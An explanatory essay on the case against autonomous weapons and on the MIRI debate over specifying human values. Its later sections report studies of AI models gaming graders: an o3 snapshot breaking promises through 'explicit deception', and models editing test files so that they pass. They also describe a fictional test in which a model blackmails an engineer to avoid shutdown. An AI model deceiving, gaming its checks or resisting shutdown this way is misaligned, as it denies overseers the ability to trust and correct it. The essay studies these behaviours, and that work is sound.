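Campaigners had already won two treaties by arguing that a weapon could not distinguish civilians from soldiers. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines owed much to the argument that a mine explodes whether a soldier or a civilian steps on it. The 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs, built on the same argument, because the bombs that fail to explode kill people years later. When Human Rights Watch took up autonomous weapons in 2011, its main question was whether they were "inherently indiscriminate". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which it helped to found, made the danger to civilians its most prominent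 argument.

The campaigners had good reason to think that machines would fail. A sensor can detect a rifle, but a farmer may carry one to guard his animals, and a fighter may have put his down for a moment or for good. Whether someone is a civilian depends on what they are doing and why, and nobody knew how to program or train software to judge that.

### The other objections

Critics also raise at least four objections that would not disappear if machines learned to make the distinction:

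| Objection | Reason | Effect of machines that could tell civilians from soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity | Something that cannot grasp what killing means should not decide who dies | None |
| Accountability | When a machine kills the wrong person, it may be that nobody is criminally responsible | Fewer such deaths, but still nobody to answer for them |
| Escalation | Weapons that react to one another at machine speed could widen a conflict before people can intervene | None |
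| Proliferation | Armed groups and abusive governments could easily obtain the weapons | Possibly worse |

The accountability objection starts from the fact that most war crimes require intent or knowledge. Suppose a commander sends out an autonomous weapon that unexpectedly kills a family. The commander did not mean to kill them, the programmer could not have foreseen it, and a court cannot try the machine. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) adds that operators may be unable to understand how an AI-based weapon reached its decision, and that victims would struggle to sue the developers. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) told governments that accountability is possible only if people keep meaningful control over weapons.

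Others doubt that the responsibility gap exists, because states and individuals keep their legal duties whatever weapon they use. The ICRC agrees that commanders remain answerable for the attacks they launch, but a court may acquit a commander who took reasonable care. Governments could narrow the gap by making commanders liable for whatever their autonomous weapons do, so the objection based on this gap depends on current law. It also partly depends on the premise that these weapons cannot reliably tell civilians from soldiers, since a weapon that made fewer mistakes would leave fewer deaths to account for.

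Better recognition could make the spread of autonomous weapons more dangerous, much as accurate face recognition makes surveillance more effective. A government that wanted to kill members of one ethnic group would find a weapon much more useful if it could tell people apart. The ICRC warns that autonomous weapons can be cheap and that current technology leaves few barriers to building them.

### A warning from supporters of the ban

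Rosert and Sauer wrote that they "unequivocally" shared the view that machines could not tell civilians from soldiers, and expected this to remain true for some time. They nonetheless advised relying most on a different argument, and gave two main reasons.

One concern was that an argument for a ban based on machines' inability to tell civilians from soldiers would lose that support if machines became able to do so. Rosert and Sauer thought such progress unlikely but not impossible, and noted that opponents of a ban were already using the possibility to draw campaigners into hypothetical debates about future technology.

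The other reason would apply even if the technology never improved. Objecting to autonomous weapons because they endanger civilians suggests that using them to kill soldiers is acceptable. Rosert and Sauer rejected that implication because soldiers have dignity too. They also feared that the emphasis on civilians would lead governments to restrict the weapons to places with few civilians, such as the high seas, instead of adopting the comprehensive ban that campaigners wanted.

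Rosert and Sauer separated the arguments against autonomous weapons before the shared premise had failed. They did not ask anyone to abandon the argument about civilians, and wrote that they favoured using "whatever valid argument there is".

### The dignity argument

Their own argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Every human being has dignity, including enemy soldiers, and it is wrong to treat a being with dignity as a mere object.
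2. Deciding to kill someone treats them as a mere object unless whoever decides understands what it means to take a human life.
3. An autonomous weapon has no such understanding. It treats its target as a data point.
4. Letting an autonomous weapon decide to kill someone therefore violates that person's dignity, however accurately it tells soldiers from civilians.
5. People should therefore make all decisions to kill, and the law should ban weapons that make those decisions themselves.

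Rosert and Sauer answer three objections. One is that they set morality against law, and they reply that the two are closely connected. Lawyers can bring moral arguments into the law of war through the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. But lawyers disagree about what the clause requires, so Rosert and Sauer would rather make the moral argument directly.

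Another objection is that it makes no difference to the dead whether a person or a machine killed them. They reply that it matters to the dying person, and quote the philosopher Peter Asaro's view that deaths without a meaningful human decision are "meaningless and arbitrary". They think it matters even more to the society that does the killing, which may lose touch with basic humanitarian norms if none of its members carries the burden. They offer little evidence for this second reply, which is a prediction about how societies behave.

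The last objection is that governments have mostly discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a humanitarian law treaty, and dignity has little place in humanitarian law. Rosert and Sauer reply that the debate could move elsewhere, for example to the UN General Assembly, and that dignity appeals to the public. In a 2018 poll, 71% of Germans opposed handing control of weapons in war to AI. This suggests that the argument would persuade people, but it isn't evidence that the argument is correct.

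Critics have also complained that dignity is too vague to support a ban. Rosert and Sauer answer that the law of war already relies on vague ideas, including proportionality and unnecessary suffering. This is a fair reply, but it does not address the harder question of whether the dignity objection applies specifically to autonomous weapons. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who reviewed the debate, concluded that these weapons offend against dignity in several senses, but that other weapons do too. She advised campaigners not to rely on dignity alone.

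Artillery shows the difficulty. A gunner who fires at map coordinates kills people without seeing them. If dignity requires someone to consider each victim, the gunner also acts wrongly under step 2. If a human decision to attack is enough, the commander who switches on an autonomous weapon may have made one. A defender of the argument can reply that the gunner at least chooses where and when the shell will land, which the user of an autonomous weapon may not know. This difference is real but one of degree, and it supports limits on how long and over how large an area a weapon may operate at least as well as it supports a ban.

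Step 3 is also a factual claim about machines, so advances in AI could weaken it. Critics of language models made a similar claim about understanding, and it weakened faster than they expected. Human Rights Watch avoids this risk by arguing that machines cannot respect the value of life because they are not living beings. This is an in-principle objection, since no improvement in AI could refute it, but its defenders have to explain why being alive should matter more than understanding.

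### The case for machines

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known argument that machines could come to obey the laws of war better than people do. Soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger and exhaustion. A robot has none of these, and because it is expendable, it can hold its fire until the target is clearly identified. Arkin cited a 2006 survey of American forces in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. He did not claim that robots could already do better, and supported a moratorium until they could.

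If Arkin is right about future machines, the principle of distinction would become an argument for using them. The law requires armies to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, so an army with a more accurate machine might even have to use it instead of its own soldiers.

Human Rights Watch accepts that soldiers and police violate rights, "sometimes egregiously", but replies that people can also uphold them, and can understand and face the consequences when they don't. This reply addresses accountability, not the number of deaths. Anyone who would still ban a weapon that killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do must explain why dignity or accountability is worth the additional civilian deaths. Rosert and Sauer's argument raises this question, but they do not address it.

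Arkin's argument also has a gap, because it compares real soldiers with machines that do not exist yet. Its strength depends on what targeting systems can actually do.

### Recognising a tank and judging a person

The autonomous weapons in use today mostly don't have to tell civilians from soldiers. According to the ICRC's position paper, armies typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and nearly always with an operator who can intervene. Even if a weapon is very good at shooting down missiles over the sea, that doesn't show whether a machine could pick out fighters in a market.

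The law helps explain why some targets are easier than others. Tanks and warships are military objectives *by nature*, because of what they are. Other objects become military objectives only because of how people use them. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that temporarily carries soldiers, then returns to carrying civilians. A weapon could recognise the bus perfectly and still attack it unlawfully. People are more difficult targets to assess, because a soldier can surrender in the seconds before a strike.

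Evidence from recent wars is mostly about whether weapons hit their targets, not whether they can identify them correctly. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that software which guides Ukrainian drones to their targets had raised their success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. The improvement came largely from overcoming Russian jamming and pilots' errors. A person still chose the target, so these figures don't measure whether the software can tell a soldier from a civilian.

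The best-known figures on how accurately software identifies militants come from Lavender, a program that suggested targets but did not attack them. In 2024 *+972 Magazine*, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that a check on a sample had found it right about 90% of the time. If the sample was typical, about 3,700 of those people had been wrongly marked. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. One officer complained that the training data had counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. A program trained on such data could match the labels perfectly and still mark civilians as militants.

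Even a much better program could kill many civilians, because they usually outnumber fighters. Suppose a weapon classifies 99% of fighters and 99% of civilians correctly, and an army releases it in a town of 10,000 civilians and 100 fighters. It would attack 99 fighters and 100 civilians.

It is unclear whether any army has used a fully autonomous weapon against people. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported in August that no case was known, although semi-autonomous weapons had appeared in Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza, Iran and the Gulf. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) said in November that armed drones that can strike independently had been deployed in a few places. No army has published figures on how often such weapons mistake civilians for fighters.

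The premise has therefore weakened only in part. Machines can recognise military equipment, and armies have relied on this for decades. We can no longer safely assume that machines will never interpret social context well enough to determine a person's status, since AI systems have advanced far beyond what most experts foresaw in 2019. But nobody has shown that any existing weapon can reliably tell civilians from fighters where the two mix. Campaigners can still justifiably say that today's weapons cannot do this safely, but not that no machine ever could.

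The ICRC also has a legal argument that does not depend on how accurate the weapons are. It says the law requires people to judge whether an attack is lawful and does not let them delegate that judgement to a machine. On this view, a commander must be confident before switching on an autonomous weapon that every strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it operates. Some governments read the law less strictly. In September 2026 Turkey told a United Nations meeting that references to human judgement and control in a draft text created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control of a weapon.

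### From distinction to human control

Campaigners have moved some way towards what Rosert and Sauer recommended. In 2012 Human Rights Watch called distinction "arguably the bedrock principle" of humanitarian law. "A Hazard to Human Rights" is organised around six human rights obligations: the right to life, peaceful assembly, dignity, non-discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy. The section on the right to life still relies mainly on what machines cannot do, but one sentence makes the kind of argument Rosert and Sauer wanted, that even if technology overcame the difficulty of assessing a target, problems such as violations of dignity would remain.

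Human Rights Watch had already written about dignity in 2014, so the change is one of emphasis. Some concerns on the new list could also become outdated. The concern about discrimination, for example, rests partly on biased training data, which developers might correct.

The ICRC asks for two bans, one on autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot predict and one on those that target people. It would allow other autonomous weapons under strict limits. It gives two arguments for the ban on targeting people. In its working paper, the ICRC says it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) also quotes an ICRC expert as saying that these weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine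 operations". If machines became much better at judging people, only the first argument would weaken.

The proposed line between targeting people and targeting objects fits the argument from distinction better than the argument from dignity. Warships and tanks usually have crews, and an autonomous weapon that sinks a warship kills sailors whom nobody individually decided to kill. Someone who fully accepts the dignity argument should object to that too. The ICRC's position is still a reasonable compromise, since it addresses the greatest danger to civilians and leaves alone weapons that armies already have and will not give up.

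The ICRC's position paper also separates the legal argument from the others. It deals with compliance with humanitarian law and, at the start, sets aside accountability, ethics, policing and proliferation as outside its scope. Someone who rejected its legal analysis would still have to answer those other concerns.

Most campaigners now ask for "meaningful human control", but for different reasons. Some think people make better judgements, some want a person whom a court can punish, and some believe only a person should decide to kill. The phrase has helped them work together. If machines came to make better judgements than people, however, the first group would have no reason to ask for human control, and the others would need to have stated their reasons separately.

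### The treaty talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. From 2024 a group of government experts worked on a draft text that combined prohibitions with rules on human judgement and control. By August 2026 the draft contained no ban on targeting people and no longer restricted the weapons to military objectives by nature, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) complained. That month the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, appealed for a binding treaty. They called the autonomous targeting of people a "moral red line", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. That wording is closer to the argument about human dignity than to the argument about telling civilians from soldiers.

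The decisive conference took place in Geneva in November 2026. The Stop Killer Robots campaign gives its count of supporters in the title of *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how negotiators weakened the proposed text. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Most governments began the week supporting negotiations on a binding protocol. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia still objected. By 3:30 a.m., the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.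 The final agreement extends the talks to 2028 without committing anyone to binding rules.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement", while campaigners called it watered down. The result does not show that any of the campaigners' objections was wrong. Russia and the United States wanted more freedom to develop the weapons, and because decisions required consensus, they did not have to persuade the majority that machines could spare civilians or that dignity was unimportant.

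### The agreement between Trump and Xi

Two days before the conference ended, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should "always be involved" in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither side had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

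In describing the agreement, Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions", which could cover every strike, but then said that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. A general who ordered a thousand autonomous drones into a city would satisfy the second version, even if the drones chose every target. That requirement would help prevent a war that nobody had decided to start, which is the concern about escalation, but civilians in the city would still depend on the drones' ability to recognise them as civilians.

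## The difficulty of telling an AI what people value

An older argument in AI safety is about machines that do exactly what their users asked, with terrible results, whereas critics of autonomous weapons fear machines that will fail to do what their users want. The older argument comes mainly from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that was studying the dangers of very capable AI long before most computer scientists took them seriously. MIRI's researchers argued that people's values are too complicated to write down for a computer, and that a powerful machine would do damage wherever the written version left something out.

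That claim became a shared premise for wider worries about *alignment*, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend. Then chatbots appeared that could discuss moral dilemmas sensibly and work out what a badly worded request meant, and some people concluded that the worries were out of date. MIRI's researchers replied that their main concern had always been something else, so the dispute became partly about what they had written years earlier.

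### The Outcome Pump and the enchanted broom

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a November 2007 essay by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, contains the best-known example. In it, you are in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and your elderly mother is inside. You have a device in your pocket called an Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine. You describe an outcome, and the device keeps resetting time until that outcome happens.

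The device can also favour some outcomes over others by giving each its own probability of a reset. Suppose you set that probability at 99% for heads and 1% for tails, then toss a fair coin. Heads avoids a reset 1% of the time and tails 99%, so the odds of ending up with tails rise from 1:1 to 99:1.

Yudkowsky imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that can reset time when the outcome you specify doesn't occur. Your mother is trapped in a burning building. The device can't take instructions in English, so you use a photograph to identify her and make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you then rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each fix leaves other disasters possible, because you also care about her health, her state of mind, the family dog and many other things you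 didn't think to mention. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes all of human morality.

Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, used a scene from the Disney film *Fantasia* in a 2017 talk. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and the broom keeps going until it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, a remark quoted in Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). One difficulty, Soares explained, was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about.

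A clever broom might keep pouring water into a cauldron that is already full. Suppose it scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise. If it is 99% sure that the cauldron is full, and one more bucket would make it 99.9% sure, then pouring the bucket raises its expected score by 0.009. Wetting the floor doesn't lower the score, which depends only on whether the cauldron is full.

### Understanding, specification and motivation

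These stories conflate three distinct problems. *Understanding* is the AI's ability to predict what people want or would approve of. *Specification* is the task of getting an account of those values that people can inspect and give to a machine as its goal. *Motivation* is whether the AI acts on those values, including when nobody is checking.

A good con artist understands what his victims want and could describe it accurately, but he doesn't want to give it to them. An AI could have the same attitude toward what people value. It could also understand people's values but refuse to describe them honestly, which is why Barnett treats specifying values as more than understanding them.

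Soares separated specification from motivation in his 2017 talk. He described an AI as a process that searches for the action *a* that maximises E[*U* | *a*], where *U* is an objective function that gives every outcome a score and E[*U* | *a*] is the expected score if the AI does *a*. Specification means finding a good *U*, and motivation means making sure that the machine really is maximising it. The broom is an example of a specification failure, because it did maximise its *U*, but the *U* was bad.

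### Barnett's argument

Barnett wrote his post in October 2023, seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4. It now opens with "I'm not saying that MIRI thought AIs wouldn't understand human values." He agrees that MIRI's researchers always expected extra difficulty in getting an AI to care about those values, but his argument is about specifying them.

Barnett says that MIRI's researchers repeatedly described specification as hard, mainly because human values are complex. Yet GPT-4, he argues, usually did what its users meant and not merely what they typed. It could also judge whether a described outcome was good or bad nearly as reliably as an ordinary person, in words anyone could read. Developers, he adds, would soon be able to use such a model's judgments as an adequate "human value function". He concludes that specification had turned out easier than MIRI had suggested, and that its researchers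 should therefore be somewhat more hopeful about alignment as a whole.

He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cared about anyone. He predicted that near-future systems would not fail dramatically at filling a cauldron or any similar task.

### What the older texts claimed

Barnett is right that MIRI presented specification as a serious problem in itself. In the abstract to an early version of *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares warned that a superintelligent machine "will act as programmed", but that the fit between human intentions and formal specification "could be poor". In a later version, he wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Barnett thinks GPT-4 made something close to this easier. In its 2017 technical agenda, MIRI called it "implausible if not impossible" to write out an operator's full intentions for a machine, even for simple tasks.

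Nobody can write a rule that picks out cats in photographs, but a program can learn to recognise them from examples. MIRI's agenda proposed this approach for values, in the hope that an AI might learn them in a similar way. Language models have since learned a great deal about values from examples, which counts against MIRI's estimate of the difficulty more than against the approach it proposed.

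MIRI's researchers are also right that they had distinguished motivation from understanding all along. The same agenda said that it was not enough for a system to work out the intended goals, since people know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway. Soares later found the same point in the abstract of his own paper, which says that even a machine that could understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". In the 2007 essay, the only safe genie is one that shares all of its user's standards of judgement. The summary that MinibearRex reposted in *seq rerun the hidden complexity of wishes* also says that the powerful being must "share" the user's criteria.

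In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay to complain that people were misrepresenting it as a claim that superintelligent machines would struggle to understand human values. He is right, since the Outcome Pump isn't an AI and has no mind. But the note doesn't answer Barnett, who had already rejected that misreading.

*The genie knows, but doesn't care*, a 2013 essay by Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, shows how specification and motivation became entangled. Bensinger imagines programmers who must give a young AI its goal before they fully understand human values. The AI later comes to understand those values perfectly, but it keeps pursuing the faulty goal it started with. Here a failure of specification causes the failure of motivation, because the AI understands human values too late for the programmers to use that understanding.

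That order of events was an additional premise, related to the expectation of a sudden jump in capability. Language models undermined this premise more clearly than the others. GPT-4 understood ordinary moral language while its developers could still retrain it. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to become so good at language before it could match people at science in general.

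The texts therefore contain at least three concerns, and the new evidence affects them differently:

| Concern | Reason given at the time | Relation to the premise that values are too hard to specify |
|---|---|---|
| An AI will follow instructions literally | Nobody can list everything they care about | Dependent |
| The goal used to build an AI will leave something out | A formal score captures only part of what its designers want | Partly dependent |
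| An AI will know what people value and pursue something else | Knowing what someone wants does not make you want it too | Independent |

### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He said the complexity of wishes mattered because it is hard to put anything at all into an AI's preferences, and harder if the thing is complicated. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might need bearings, but better ones are no reason to expect it to work. Barnett answered, fairly, that Yudkowsky had rebutted a claim Barnett never made. The comparison is still relevant to Barnett's conclusion, because it explains how someone could accept that specification had become easier and remain almost as pessimistic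 as before.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good outcome requires success at both specification and motivation, and that the chances of success are 0.3 and 0.1. The chance of both is then 0.03. If language models raise the chance of success at specification to 0.9, the chance of both rises to 0.09. The two sides could agree on these figures even if Barnett emphasized that the prospects have tripled and Yudkowsky that they are still dreadful. Soares estimated that choosing what an AI should aim at was less than a fifth of the whole problem, so it isn't surprising that the news about GPT-4 did little to change his view.

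Bensinger expected that making an AI care about what people value would be harder than making it understand what they value, because reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs. A system that reasons badly about psychology will probably also reason badly about economics and physics, and will fail at its tasks, but a system that doesn't care about people can be just as good at physics. One reader objected that developers can penalise a model in training for acting on the wrong preferences, just as they penalise it for wrong answers. Bensinger replied that an AI might want something unrelated, such as calculating digits of pi, and behave well because it has worked out that good behaviour will serve that goal, which would leave nothing for training to penalise.

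Another exchange was about how to measure complexity. Yudkowsky's essay referred to the *Kolmogorov complexity* of a person's judgements, *K*(*V*), which is the length of the shortest computer program that would reproduce them. GPT-4 was not evidence that *K*(*V*) is small. But once a good language model *M* is available, the program could just be "ask the model what is good", so the additional length needed, *K*(*V* | *M*), may be very small. Barnett accepted a reader's summary of his view along these lines. Bensinger objected that "phone a stranger and ask what is good" is also a short program, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Other readers pointed out that the comparison is a little unfair, because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing of the situation, while a language model could be part of the AI making the decision.

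A better objection was that a good model of the world also makes bad goals easier to describe. Suppose training favours simple goals, with each extra bit of description halving a goal's chances. If "do what people value" takes 110 bits given such a model and "do whatever earns approval" takes 100, training is about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as likely to produce the approval-seeker, as long as both goals lead to equally good behaviour during training. These figures are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones. But the example shows that making human values easier to describe may not help if the alternatives become easier to describe too.

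### Ordinary judgement or an idealised standard

Soares also thought that Barnett's standard for specification was too low. He said the difficult part had always been "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", rather than knowing to call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and your car has a flat tyre.

One reader suggested that the two men meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant what you learn by asking people what they value and what they would do in various situations. MIRI's writers often meant something closer to *coherent extrapolated volition*, Yudkowsky's term for roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought further. GPT-4 could report ordinary judgements, but working out these idealised values might require new moral ideas, and the reader thought developing those would be as difficult as original scientific research.

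MIRI's idealised standard predates GPT-4. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that no set of training data could fully convey what "good" means, because people haven't imagined most of the borderline cases and would have to argue them out. But some texts also support Barnett. The 2007 essay is about "all the judgments you would make", which sounds like an ordinary person's judgement. MIRI also recommended that developers begin with limited tasks, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, and thought that even these would be difficult to specify. Yudkowsky has also said that when he calls alignment difficult, he means getting an AI that won't kill everyone, which is a much lower standard than perfection.

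Judgement as good as a sensible person's can work well for answering questions but may fail when a capable system searches for its errors. Suppose a judge wrongly approves one bad plan in 1,000, and its errors are independent. If someone submits ten bad plans, the chance that the judge approves at least one is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%. If a powerful AI searches through 10,000 bad plans for one that the judge will approve, the chance is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%. Withstanding this kind of search was a large part of what MIRI meant by values that are safe to optimise, and answering moral questions well is poor evidence that a model has met that standard.

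Barnett asked Soares to name something that people could do and language models would not manage by, say, 2028. Soares doubted that this would test their disagreement, but he suggested training a model only on texts from before 1990, asking it what superintelligent machines should do, and seeing whether it came up with an idea like coherent extrapolated volition by itself. He added that this would test the relevant ability only tangentially, since such ideas contain very little of what is worth optimising for. Today's models might do better at this than he expected. AI systems now produce original mathematics, so it would be unwise to assume that they cannot produce original moral philosophy.

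Specifying what people value is now a much smaller problem for everyday requests, but it remains unsolved for a goal that a far more capable system could safely pursue without limit. Soares thought the way forward was probably to specify values indirectly, by directing an AI towards whatever careful people would conclude, and that motivation was the harder problem.

### Evidence that models learn to please the grader

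In 2023 the argument about motivation was mostly theoretical. Researchers have since begun to test it on real models, and one set of experiments is directly relevant to Bensinger's reply about good behaviour driven by the wrong goal.

Developers train models partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task, an automated *grader* scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The model might learn to do what its developers intend, or it might learn to do whatever it thinks the grader will reward, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell the two apart by watching what the model does.

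Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The documents for one copy described a grader that preferred one style of computer code and users who preferred another. The documents for the other copy swapped the preferences. None of the documents showed an AI acting on them, so the model had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then set both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated

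gap = *R*(grader prefers style *f*, users prefer the alternative) − *R*(grader prefers the alternative, users prefer *f*)

where *R* is how often the model wrote in style *f*. A positive gap means that the model sided with the grader. Other pairs of copies set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, or against an invented European law.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known party. The method mostly identified the right party, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests.

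They then applied it to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence on the model grew as training went on. When the documents set two other parties against each other, their relative influence changed much less.

A further experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. These are the shares of about 300 runs in which it broke the promise:

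| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise were higher when the grader rewarded finishing the task, about twice as high for the early snapshot and about 68 times as high for the late one. The late snapshot had already been breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

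In one transcript, the late snapshot recalled that OpenAI's leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. The snapshot described its own plan as "explicit deception" and carried it out. The researchers picked this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such reasoning occurs, but it clearly shows a model that understood what its developers wanted and did something else.

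This is good evidence that understanding does not guarantee motivation, but much weaker evidence for MIRI's more alarming expectations. The experiments covered a single training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. They left out the safety training that companies add before release, so they can't show how the finished product behaved. They also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval as an end in itself from one that seeks it to protect some other goal, and MIRI worries most about the second kind. Højmark and colleagues doubt that the method will keep working on more capable models, which might notice that someone has tampered with their beliefs.

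The study also shows that the old problem of specification now arises in the reward used to train models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks and rewarded any solution that passed the tests. Both learned to edit the test files. Their developers could have explained in plain English that this was cheating, and the models could have understood, but the reward depended only on whether the tests passed. It left out part of what the developers cared about, just as distance from the building did in Yudkowsky's story. One of these models, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, was also far more sensitive than the original model to the grader's supposed wishes about coding style. Its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, against 33 for the original. For the other, based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15.

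### Evidence that training can improve motives

Other experiments give more reason for hope. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own Claude, sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests. In one test, a model about to be shut down discovered that the engineer responsible was having an affair, and could blackmail him to stay in operation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what kind of training would prevent such behavior. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail story and so could not have included it.

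Across three such tests, Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. A larger set of these examples with explanations, about 85 million tokens (word fragments), reduced it to about 1%.

Kutasov and colleagues then matched that result with only 3 million tokens of a different kind of data. In these examples, a user had an ethical dilemma and the AI, which faced no temptation itself, gave thoughtful advice. The resulting model also did best on a broader automated check for misbehaviour, whereas training on near-copies of the tests had not improved scores on separate checks of this kind. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite the advice to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's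 statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In separate runs, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

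These results count against the strongest pessimism about motivation. If nobody could put anything complicated into an AI's preferences, training a model to give advice should not have changed what it did when acting for itself. The models could already understand moral reasoning, which probably gave the training something to build on. This somewhat supports Barnett's view that progress on understanding and specification would make the rest of the problem easier.

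But behaviour in tests is indirect evidence of motives. Højmark and colleagues point out that alignment training might merely teach a reward-seeking model what the grader rewards in more situations. The advice experiment makes that explanation less plausible, because the training was so unlike the test, but doesn't rule it out. Kutasov and colleagues also found that a model could give different answers when asked what Claude believed and what it believed itself. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later and better-behaved model. A model can evidently learn a description of good character without fully adopting it.

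Good behaviour on a test may also not carry over to other situations. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the tests, its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues report that it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those tests. How far the improvement spreads seems to depend heavily on the kind of training.

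Neither study provides much evidence about systems far more capable than the ones it tested. Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence on how their methods work at larger scales, and they don't claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating. They call the alignment of superintelligent AI "still an unsolved problem". Researchers also can't safely recreate in full the temptations that a model capable of serious damage would face.

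How much this difficulty matters depends partly on how good an AI's motives need to be. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* suggests, more hopefully than Yudkowsky and Soares, that AIs with strange motives might still reliably refuse to seize power. But it calls relying on this "extremely dangerous" for systems smarter than people. If the essay is right, developers could succeed without giving an AI exactly human values, but they would still need to know how its motives hold up in untested situations.

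### Two ways to misread the change

The concern about motivation never depended on AIs being morally ignorant, as MIRI said in print years before GPT-4, and the o3 experiments have since provided evidence for it that was lacking in 2023. Chatbots' good answers to moral questions are therefore not a reason to stop worrying about alignment. Barnett doesn't claim that they are, though people who cite him sometimes do.

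The opposite mistake is to keep presenting the genie and the broom as forecasts of how an AI will treat an ordinary request. A current model asked to get somebody's mother out of a burning building will not propose blowing up the building. A writer who still uses the story to show that computers can't grasp what people mean is repeating a concern that is no longer justified. The story is still a good way to explain why maximising a simple score is dangerous, and developers still train models with simple scores. But the writer needs to state that purpose, because most readers will otherwise think the story is about misunderstanding.

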